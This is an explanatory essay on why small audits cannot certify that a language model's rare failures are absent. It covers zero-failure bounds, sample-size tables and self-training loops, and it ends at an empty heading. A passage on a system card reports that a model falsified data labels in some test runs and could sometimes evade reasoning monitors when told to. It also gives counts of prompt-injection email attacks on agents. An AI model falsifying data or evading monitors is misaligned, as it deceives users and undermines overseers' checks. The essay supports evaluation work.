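# Why small audits cannot certify the absence of rare model failures

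## What an audit measures and what it would mean to certify a model

An audit of a language model is a quality check by sampling. Graders judge each answer in a sample as acceptable or as a failure, and the tally serves as evidence about the far larger number of answers that nobody will grade. Manufacturers check batches of parts in much the same way, and engineers have long tested safety software on a sample of the demands it will meet in service. Sampling is good at finding common faults. If a model gets one answer in five wrong, a few dozen graded answers are enough to show it. Rare faults are harder to catch, and they add up in deployment, because evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

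A clean audit is one in which the graders found no failures. Whether it counts as a pass depends on what the audit measured and what someone wants to conclude from it. The everyday term "reliable" is too vague to specify either.

### Failures and failure rates

A failure is an answer that does not meet a stated requirement, and someone has to choose that requirement. A wrong drug dose is a failure on nearly any definition, while a refusal or a curt tone may or may not be. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the vocabulary of traditional software reliability to language models, and usefully distinguishes the failure from the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred. The oracle may be a specification, an automated check or a human reviewer, and it can miss real failures or flag acceptable answers. Someone also has to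 choose the unit to judge, which for a customer-support service might be a whole conversation about one disputed bill. A single answer, judged as a failure or not, is the simplest unit and is enough to explain the statistics of small audits.

The failure rate, p, is the probability that one answer, to an input drawn from a stated distribution, is a failure. The second half of that definition does a lot of the work. Write D(x) for the share of all queries that are query x, and q(x) for the probability that the model's answer to x is a failure. Then

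p = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all queries x.

Zhao gives the same sum for conventional software, where D is called the operational profile. For such software, q(x) is always 0 or 1 because a deterministic program responds to a fixed input the same way every time. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their q(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A model therefore has a failure rate only relative to a distribution of inputs. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) evaluated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Zhao cites these scores to show this dependence on inputs. Suppose each set represents one kind of question. The same model would then get about 13% of answers wrong for a user who sends nine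 questions of the first kind for every one of the second, and about 41% wrong for a user with the opposite mix.

In the strict sense, an audit is a sample of n answers to queries drawn from the distribution at issue. Testers often choose inputs differently, with good reason. Zhao distinguishes acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use, from debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix their causes and therefore favors hard or suspicious inputs. Fixing many faults may barely reduce how often a system fails. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years on average. In Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes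 a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

The same caution applies to hard test sets for language models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that automated graders scored a new version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the desired behavior on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI selected these conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 9% scored as noncompliant is therefore a rate for hard conversations, not an estimate of p for ChatGPT's users at large.

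### Certification

Certifying a model means showing, at a stated confidence level, that its failure rate is below a stated target. This requires more than an estimate below the target. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an operator will accept a support service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on severe failures per conversation, roughly the highest rate still compatible with the test results, is below 2.5%. The tests give an estimated rate of 1.8% but an upper bound of 2.9%, so the operator should not accept the service. The true rate may well be under 2.5%, but there is too little evidence to show it.

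The confidence level describes the decision rule for certifying models. If a team applied a valid 95% rule to many models whose true failure rates were at or above the target, it would wrongly certify at most about one in twenty of them.

Any such certificate has two limits. First, it covers only one version of the system. Zhao counts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its standing instructions, its sampling settings and any documents it retrieves as parts of the configuration, and a change to any of them can make earlier evidence less relevant. Second, it covers how often the system fails, not how bad each failure is. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note, a system can be reliable and still unsafe if its failures are few but catastrophic. A failure rate that would be a strict target for clumsy phrasing may be far too lax for errors in drug doses.

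### Two ways for a failure to be rare

In the sum above, a failure rate of one in 10,000 can arise in two ways. D(x) may be small and q(x) large, which means that people seldom ask the questions on which the model often fails. Or D(x) may be large and q(x) tiny, which means that the model answers a common question properly almost every time, but very rarely the random choice of words leads it to a bad answer.

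Jones and colleagues call q(x) the elicitation probability of a query, and one way they estimate it is by sampling many outputs for the same query and counting. Many queries turned out to have small but nonzero values, below one in a hundred, including queries that the models mostly refused. Their paper uses separate measures for the two kinds of rarity. "Behavior frequency" is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it picks up queries that produce the failure routinely. "Aggregate risk" is the probability of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single answer,

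1 − (1 − q(x₁)) · (1 − q(x₂)) · … · (1 − q(xₙ)),

and it can be high even where every individual q is low, because small chances compound over many queries.

An audit that grades one answer per query cannot tell the two apart. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of evaluation results into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions. For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p, the split is

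p(1 − p) = Var[q(x)] + E[q(x) · (1 − q(x))],

with data noise first and prediction noise second. If every query has the same small q, the first term vanishes. If some queries always fail and the rest never do, the second vanishes. The left-hand side is the same either way, and so are the odds of a clean audit.

Whether it helps to repeat the same queries depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose a team that found no failures in 300 answers has the model answer the same 300 queries a hundred times each and grades all 30,000 results. If every query has a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, the team should expect about three failures. If the failures occur only on a kind of question missing from the 300, it will find none, however many times it repeats the queries. Wang shows more generally that averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang also finds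 that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two when evaluators compare pairs of models on the same benchmark questions. But those comparisons measure ordinary accuracy, and the same may not hold for failures at a rate of one in 10,000.

The boundary between the two sources is a little blurred in practice. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. The failures look like bad luck if all the formats count as one question, but if each format counts as its own input, the model often fails on a few of them.

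### The self-training loop

The problem of the clean audit becomes pressing when a model changes often and with little human involvement. This happens in a self-training loop, which repeatedly retrains a model on data that it or its predecessors produced. Developers use these loops because text and answers from people are slow and expensive to collect. In an early version, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes responses, scores them, trains on preferences derived from those scores and repeats the process.

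*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how R-Zero, a more recent loop, trains models on mathematics problems. It starts with two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver. Training first rewards the questioner for writing problems on which about half of the solver's repeated attempts give its most common answer. The questioner then writes a new batch of problems, the solver attempts each one several times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct. A filter drops the problems on which the solver's answers agreed too much or too little. The solver trains on the rest, and the next round begins. No person checks the problems or the answers.

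A small sample is enough to detect some of the ways loops of this sort can fail. Li and colleagues drew 200 of R-Zero's problems from each of five rounds and had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they were valid, meaning free of missing conditions, contradictions and similar flaws. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. With 200 problems per round, the standard error of each figure is only three or four percentage points, much smaller than the drop.

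Performance on rare subjects can also decline early. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), this happens when cautious sampling settings remove unusual material from the text a model generates and that text becomes the next training set. The model's everyday answers could stay as good as ever during this decline.

Outside checks are the natural safeguard. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) argues, from a theoretical analysis of linear regression, that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, can keep retraining from degrading the model. But human checking is slow. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built on professional work tasks, experts graded the output on 220 tasks and took over an hour per comparison on average. At that pace, each round of 300 gradings would take over 300 hours of expert time. Short answers are faster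 to grade than GDPval's work products, but medical answers still need a grader who knows medicine.

Published human evaluations tend to be small. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that most had people grade 100 outputs or fewer, which they attribute to funding, the number of available evaluators and the complexity of the grading. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) found that the panels in 71 studies generally had five members or fewer. Even OpenAI, which had more than 170 clinicians contribute to its work on sensitive conversations, reports expert comparisons on 507 to 677 examples per topic. By comparison, Li and colleagues gave their loops a budget of 10,000 candidate problems per round.

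Grades from before a retraining don't help much either, because they are for answers from a different model. A cheaper automatic grader can grade more answers on the same budget, though Zhao warns that agreement between judges is not enough to reveal a bias they share.

### An example: 300 answers a round

Suppose a developer retrains a general-purpose assistant in rounds on the assistant's own output. After each round, people grade 300 answers to queries drawn at random from ordinary traffic, which is a respectable effort by the standards just described. Assume, generously, that the graders make no mistakes.

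Suppose one query in 1,000 is a question about drug doses. These questions form a high-stakes slice, where a slice is a subset of inputs that share some property. Slices this small are realistic. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages (one in 2,000) contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

After one of the rounds, the model starts to fail on a tenth of the drug-dose questions and nowhere else. It might fail every time on one question in ten, or one time in ten on all of them; the overall failure rate is the same:

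p = 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

Suppose an assistant answers a million queries a day. About 1,000 of them concern drug doses, and about 100 of those get a bad answer. People who never ask about doses won't encounter these failures, but a nurse who asks only about doses will get a bad answer about 10% of the time.

The graders check all 300 answers and find no failures. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or one in a hundred. For this assistant, a rate of one in a hundred would mean 10,000 failures a day, so the developer can't conclude from the audit that the round did no harm, or even that the model is safe to release.

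## What zero failures in a sample proves

The drug-dose example ended with a bound of about 3/300, or one in a hundred. That bound comes from a short calculation that starts with the chance of a clean audit at a given failure rate.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the failure rate is p and graders judge n answers to queries drawn independently from the distribution at issue. Each answer is acceptable with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n answers are acceptable is therefore

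P(clean audit) = (1 − p)^n.

This chance falls as p rises. With 300 answers and a failure rate of 5%, it is about one in five million, so a clean audit is overwhelming evidence against a rate that high. With a failure rate of 0.5% it is 22%, and a clean audit would be no great surprise. Somewhere in between, a clean audit becomes too unlikely to put down to luck. The usual convention, 95% confidence, draws the line where the chance is 5%:

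(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an audit of n independently sampled cases finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any failure rate above this bound would produce an audit with no failures less than 5% of the time. For n = 300, 0.05^(1/300) is about 0.9901, so the bound is about 0.99%.

The same formula appears in medicine, where early trials are often too small to show any harm. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply it to cisplatin, a cancer drug. A common starting dose may cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and researchers want a second treatment that protects against it. If seven patients take the second treatment and none loses hearing, the upper limit on the rate of hearing loss, at 90% confidence, is 28%. That is just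 low enough to rule out 31%, since the limit with six patients would be 32%. The result justifies little more than a larger trial. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless because no patient has been harmed.

A version of the formula simple enough for mental arithmetic comes from taking logarithms of both sides:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Both approximations raise the result slightly, so the rule is always conservative. For 10 answers it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 30 answers it gives 10% against 9.5%, and for 300 the difference is less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

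The rule's origin is unknown. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. Later writers tend to credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published on it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, call it "Hanley's simple formula" and recommend it for samples of more than 30. They were surgeons in Cologne, writing when endoscopic surgery was booming and some of their colleagues were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They argued that a disaster absent from one surgeon's series may still happen to the next patient.

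### Other confidence levels, and limits with one side or two

The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, rounded up. For a confidence level other than 95%, the auditor replaces 0.05 with the chance of a misleading clean audit they will accept.

| Confidence | Accepted chance of a clean audit | Constant to divide by n | Bound after 300 clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.3 | 0.76% |
| 95% | 5% | 3.0 | 0.99% |
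| 97.5% | 2.5% | 3.7 | 1.22% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.6 | 1.52% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.75% |

Extra confidence is fairly cheap. Cutting the accepted chance of error tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, does not even double the bound.

The table includes a 97.5% row because one-sided and two-sided limits are often confused. All the limits in the table are one-sided, so they cap the failure rate from above but set no lower bound. Statistical software more often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which also has a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a clean audit the lower limit is zero, but the upper limit still allows only a 2.5% chance of error, so the software reports 1.22% for 300 clean answers instead of 0.99%. Both figures are correct, but the one-sided 95% limit is the natural choice for certification, which only requires showing that the failure rate is no higher than the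 target.

### What 300 clean answers leave open

The bound is only one point on the curve that relates the true failure rate to the chance of finding no failures. The next table gives that chance for an audit of 300 answers at a range of true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean audit of 300 |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 5 million |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
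| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 97% |
| 0 | 100% |

The second row from the bottom shows the assistant that began to fail on a tenth of its drug-dose questions. An audit of 300 answers has only a 3% chance of including any failure. A clean audit is therefore 97% likely if the round of training did this damage and certain if it did none, so it is almost no evidence of which happened. Even if the fault persisted for ten rounds and graders checked 300 new answers after each, they would have only a 26% chance of finding any failure.

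Even an audit that happened to catch a failure would give a poor estimate of the rate. One failure in 300 is an observed rate of 0.33%, about 33 times the true rate of one in 10,000. An audit of this size can't produce an estimate of one in 10,000, because the smallest nonzero rate it can observe is 1/300.

### What "95% confidence" means

The bound comes from assuming a failure rate and calculating the chance of a clean audit. It does not show a 95% probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.99%. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how common good and bad models were to begin with. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, draw the same distinction for language-model evaluations. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. People often mistake it for a Bayesian "credible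 interval", which has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

Suppose a team certifies a model's failure rate as "below 1%" whenever an audit of 300 answers finds no failures. If 1,000 models each fail on exactly 1% of answers, about 49 will pass. That is within the one in twenty that a 95% rule allows, yet all 49 certificates are wrong. If the 1,000 models each fail on one answer in 10,000 instead, about 970 will pass and every certificate will be right. The 95% is the same in both cases, so the team cannot use it to determine which case it is in.

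The bound is an upper limit, and a second misreading is to treat it as an estimate. A clean audit of 300 is no reason to think that the failure rate is near 0.99%. The rate might be one in a million, and the audit would look the same. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a version of this problem in drug regulation. When a side effect shows up only after a drug has gone on sale, companies following the guidance it describes use the rule of three to assign the effect a frequency, based on the trials in which it never occurred. This can make such an effect seem more common than it is. In a trial of 3,000 patients, for instance, an effect that never occurred gets a frequency of one in 1,000, which is three times the observed frequency of an effect that occurred once.

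### Why the usual margin of error shrinks to nothing

Most reports of evaluation results, if they give error bars at all, use a different formula. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

The quantity under the root estimates the sampling variance, using p̂ in place of the unknown p. When graders find no failures, p̂ is zero, so the term after the ± is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether they graded three answers or three million. Taken literally, this interval would mean that the failure rate is certainly zero, but a model that sometimes fails can still produce a sample with no failures.

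Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies, have the same defect. If all 300 answers in a sample are acceptable, every resample will contain only acceptable answers.

The normal formula can still give impossible limits when a sample contains a few failures. One failure in 300 gives an interval from −0.32% to 0.99%, and the lower limit stays negative until there are four failures. Bowyer and colleagues show that, on real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some normal intervals have zero width and others extend outside the range from 0 to 100%.

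They also measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy by drawing accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulating many evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and computing intervals for each. At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over accuracies that mostly lay far from 0 or 100%, and the formula does much worse for rare failures. When the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and n is 300, 97% of audits find no failures, and each of those yields a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 3% of the time.

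The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoids the problem because it never estimates a variance. It applies the reasoning of the zero-failure bound to any number of failures. If an audit finds k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. For one failure in 300, the interval runs from 0.008% to 1.84%, and the upper limit is nearly double the normal formula's. With k = 0 and the full 5% on the upper side, the upper limit reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). "Exact" here means that the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever that rate is.

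The exact interval often contains the true rate more than 95% of the time, which makes it wider than it needs to be. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927 that calculates the variance from each candidate value of the true rate p instead of from the observed rate p̂. On average, over many evaluations of ordinary accuracy, the Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95%. But average coverage is a poor guide for certification. After 300 answers with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.89%. A model that fails on 0.9% of answers has a 6.6% chance of producing no failures in 300, so a team that used the Wilson limit to certify models as below 0.9% would wrongly pass such a model more than 5% of the time. The exact bound for the same result is 0.99%, which is too high to certify the model as below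 0.9%.

### Finite batches

More clean answers always lower the bound, but never to zero, because 0.05^(1/n) is less than 1 for every n. So an audit of any size would probably miss failures that are rare enough.

The exception is a batch of fixed size that graders can check in full. Suppose that a model gave N answers yesterday, that D of them are failures, and that graders check n of them at random without checking any answer twice. The audit is clean only if all D failures are among the N − n answers that nobody graded. The chance of that is a product of D fractions:

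If D of a model's N outputs are failures, and an audit checks n outputs chosen at random without replacement, the probability that the audit finds no failures is

P(clean audit) = (N − n)/N · (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1).

The bound is the largest D for which this chance is still at least 5%. If graders check 300 answers from a batch of 1,000 and find no failures, the bound at 95% confidence is eight failures in the batch. If they check 900 and find none, it is one. If they check 951 and find none, it is zero, because a single failure would have had less than a 5% chance of being among the 49 unchecked answers. Graders would have to check all 1,000 answers to be certain that the batch has no failures.

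*Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries in a city. Reports of no burglary from 99% of residents are much stronger evidence that none took place than the same reports from 10%, though neither proves it.

The training data in a self-training loop are a finite batch, but the size of the batch matters only when the sample is a large fraction of it. If a checker picked 300 at random from the 10,000 candidate problems in a round of Li and colleagues' loops and found them all valid, up to 97 of the 10,000 could still be flawed. The ordinary bound, which ignores batch size, would be 99.

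Complete inspection also covers only the batch inspected. Graders who check all 1,000 of yesterday's answers know exactly how many were failures. But those answers are only a sample for estimating how often the model will fail tomorrow, and finding no failures among them gives an upper bound of 0.30% on that rate.

### Published results with zero failures

AI developers now report zero failures fairly often, and the formula turns each such result into an upper bound on the failure rate if the number of trials is known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September 2026, includes several of these results along with the number of trials. Some are for the model itself, and others are for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on it.

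| What did not occur | Trials | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at the highest severity level in simulated coding work | 54,218 tasks | 0.0055% (1 in 18,000) |
| False data labels after a warning about the harm they would do | 20,000 runs | 0.015% (1 in 6,700) |
| Successful attacks by an email that an attacker kept refining | 2,638 attempts | 0.11% (1 in 880) |
| Misaligned behavior in response to misleading hints | 151 tasks | 2.0% (1 in 51) |
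| Failures to adapt to an explicit change of permissions | 17 cases | 16% (1 in 6) |

The first two bounds are far below anything an audit of a few hundred answers could support, but the last two are not. OpenAI reports the result for misleading hints as 0.00%, but 151 tasks are too few to justify two decimal places.

The second row also shows that a smaller test could easily have missed a real failure. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task, first without the warning. The model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of showing no falsification.

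The bounds depend on what counts as a trial. In another test of the dots agents, OpenAI ran 100 simulations, each with 500 incoming emails, including 166 attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. Counting each of the 16,600 attack emails as a trial gives a bound of 0.018%, while counting each simulation gives 3.0%. The larger figure is safer because the formula requires independent trials, but emails that reach the same agent in the same simulation may well succeed or fail together. The 2,638 attempts in the table have a similar weakness because they come from 100 chains in which each new email built on the results of the one before. If only the chains count as trials, the bound rises from 0.11% to 3.0%.

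What a count of zero proves also depends on how the evaluators looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero harms how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. The zero in the first row counts flags from OpenAI's monitor, which read the model's written reasoning, so the bound applies only to behavior that the monitor would flag. In separate tests, OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

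A score of zero failures puts no upper bound on the true failure rate unless the number of runs is known. A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 0.00% on a benchmark for circumventing restrictions and 0.0% on a test of whether it attacks a planted decoy, but doesn't give the number of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.29% on the first benchmark. Since the smallest nonzero score possible in n runs is 1/n, that result took at least about 340 runs. If the new model was also run 340 times, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.9%, about three times the older model's score, and the two scores would be no evidence of an improvement. With 34,000 runs, the improvement would be beyond reasonable doubt.

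Comparing two models is even harder when neither fails in its sample. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small language model to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. A failure was a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Typical samples of 2,000 runs contained no failures from either the original model or the retrained one. Each result gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, but together they can't show whether the training made failures rarer, made them more common or had no effect. A developer whose audits find no failures before and after a round of self-training can't tell either. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand runs to find by direct counting that their training had helped.

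## How many samples a failure rate of one in ten thousand requires

The zero-failure bound uses the size of an audit to give the highest failure rate that finding no failures cannot rule out. A developer who wants to certify a model usually has to work in the other direction, starting with a target failure rate, perhaps set by a regulator or by a hospital that plans to use the model, and calculating how many answers to grade.

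### Working back from the target

Suppose the developer wants to show, with confidence C, that the failure rate is below a target p. The equation behind the zero-failure bound, (1 − p)^n = 1 − C, still applies, but now the unknown is n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to the next whole number. For a target of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence,

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8,

so the model has to give 29,956 acceptable answers in a row.

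Engineers call this a demonstration test. The tester fixes the number of trials and the number of allowed failures (here zero) before the first trial. The next table gives the number of failure-free trials needed for a range of targets.

| Target failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
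| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

An audit of 300 answers suits a target failure rate of one in 100. A target ten times stricter requires a sample ten times larger, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence adds only about 54%. The sample size does not depend on how many queries the model will later answer. For a target of one in 10,000, a developer needs 29,956 clean answers whether the assistant gets a million queries a day or a billion, although at a billion a day that rate means 100,000 failures daily.

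The assistant that began to fail on a tenth of its drug-dose questions had an overall failure rate of one in 10,000. A random sample of 29,956 of its answers would include about 30 on drug doses, and about three of those would be failures. The chance of finding at least one failure is 95%, compared with 3% for the audit of 300.

### Good models that fail the test

A 95% test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that misses the target. It can also fail a model that meets the target. Quality engineers call the first risk the consumer's risk, because the buyer receives the bad batch, and the second the producer's risk, because the manufacturer has a good batch rejected.

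A zero-failure test keeps the consumer's risk low but makes the producer's risk high, so it often rejects models that meet the target. A model that fails on one answer in 20,000 is twice as good as a target of one in 10,000, but it will still produce about 1.5 failures on average in 29,956 answers. Its chance of passing is 0.99995^29,956, or 22%. A model ten times as good as the target still fails the test 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about one in 580,000, which is 58 times lower than the target.

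If an audit finds one failure in 29,956 answers, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 6,300. The developer can still certify the model against a looser target, but not at one in 10,000, even though the observed rate is only a third of that.

The usual remedy is to grade more answers and allow a few failures. If the test allows k failures, the developer chooses n so that a model exactly at the target would have only a 5% chance of producing k or fewer:

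Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. With k = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula. The next table applies it to a target of one in 10,000 and shows how often a good model would fail each test.

| Allowed failures | Answers to grade | Model twice as good as the target fails | Model ten times as good fails |
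|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 61% | 3% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 54% | 1% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 23% | almost never |

Allowing one failure increases the number of answers to grade by more than half. This helps a model that is far better than the target, but does little for one that is only twice as good. Even with three failures allowed in 77,500 answers, a model twice as good as the target is more likely to fail the audit than to pass. Reducing its risk of failing to 5% requires about 314,000 answers, with up to 22 failures allowed. Developers who expect their model to be only twice as good as the target therefore need about ten times as many answers as the zero-failure formula gives.

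A developer also cannot choose a row from the table after seeing the result. Suppose a team plans a zero-failure test, finds one failure in the 29,956 answers, and extends the test to 47,400 answers as if it had planned to allow one failure. A model exactly at the target rate now has a 5% chance of passing with no failures in the first batch, plus a 2.6% chance of passing with one failure in the first batch and none in the extra answers. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, so the test provides about 92% confidence instead of 95%.

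### The hours of grading

At three minutes an answer, 29,956 answers take about 1,500 hours to grade. That is 37 weeks of full-time work for one person, or seven and a half weeks for a panel of five who split the answers with no overlap. An audit of 300 answers takes 15 hours.

Raising the confidence to 99% would take about 2,300 hours, and allowing three failures at 95% confidence would take about 3,900. A target of one in 100,000 would take 15,000 hours even with no failures allowed. Three minutes per answer is also optimistic for difficult material. If each answer took an hour, roughly the pace of the experts who compared work products for *GDPval*, the basic test would take 30,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

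A well-funded company could pay for 1,500 hours of grading once. It is much harder to do so every time the model changes.

### Why the count restarts when the system changes

Suppose graders have checked 20,000 answers without finding a failure when the developer replaces the model with a new version. Keeping those results and grading only the remaining 9,956 answers would be unsafe, for a reason that *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about critical software. Repairing a fault ought to improve a program, but the repair can add a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm the new fault could do. Tests run before the repair provide no information about it.

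A good record of past repairs is not enough to show that the latest one is harmless. If 95% of a team's earlier repairs were harmless, the latest still has perhaps a 5% chance of being harmful, which is a large doubt for a claim about failures at a rate of one in 10,000. Littlewood sees no good grounds for high confidence in a particular repair except running the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. His conservative advice is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair.

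"Reliability growth" models are a less strict alternative. They fit a curve to the successive gaps between failures as engineers test and repair a program, then extrapolate it to the current version. This uses all the data, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that the last repair was not an unlucky one. The gains also shrink as the work goes on. In Littlewood's example, a command and control system had an estimated 289 seconds of running time between failures after 6,380 seconds of testing and 40 failures. By the 130th failure, total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 seconds, but the estimated gap had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so later repairs remove faults that are harder to find and cause fewer failures.

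Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One never failed, while the other failed ten times and engineers fixed the cause each time. Neither now has any known defects, but only the clean run is good evidence that the next 10,000 hours will go well. The other program will probably show new defects. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the software, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data.

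Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that restarting the count after a failure can be too lenient, although it sounds like the strictest possible policy. An early failure is a sign of poor work, and a regulator who then sets the same test again ignores it. A team that can retry without limit will also pass eventually by luck, even if its repairs achieve nothing. The same is true of a loop that retrains a model until it passes. If every version fails on exactly one answer in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of passing the 29,956-answer test, and after 14 rounds at least one is more likely than not to have passed.

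Littlewood and Wright propose counting failures from before a repair as evidence about the repaired version. Their Bayesian calculation starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and updates after each result, so a test can be extended after a failure. For a target of one failure in 1,000 trials at 99% confidence, the first test requires 4,602 trials without a failure. If the system fails on trial 1,000, the repaired version needs another 5,635 clean trials, more than the original test, but it needs only 2,033 if the failure comes on trial 4,602.

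That discount for a late failure is hard to reconcile with treating the repaired system as new, because it gives credit for trials that an older version passed. Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the target as the chance of completing a given number of future trials without a failure. With this kind of target, a failure always makes the next test longer. When they set the target so that the first test is again 4,602 trials, a system that fails on the last one needs at least 4,627 more. They concede that even this is not fully conservative, because their model assumes that a repair never raises the true failure rate.

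The argument for restarting is even stronger after another round of training. When an engineer repairs a conventional program, colleagues can read the changed lines and work out what else they affect. Training adjusts the weights, which the model uses to compute every answer, and nobody can list the questions on which its behavior has changed. In a self-training loop, the model can also be trained on its own errors from the previous round.

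Certifying every version in a ten-round loop at one in 10,000 would therefore take 299,560 clean answers and about 15,000 hours of grading. A developer who plans to release only the last version could certify that one alone, with a tenth of the work. But if it fails the test, the developer won't know which of the ten rounds caused the problem, and small audits along the way would probably have missed it.

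Prior evidence about a model can sometimes reduce the number of trials needed, but that evidence must be justified separately. Without such evidence, each version of the model requires the full number of trials.

### Aircraft software

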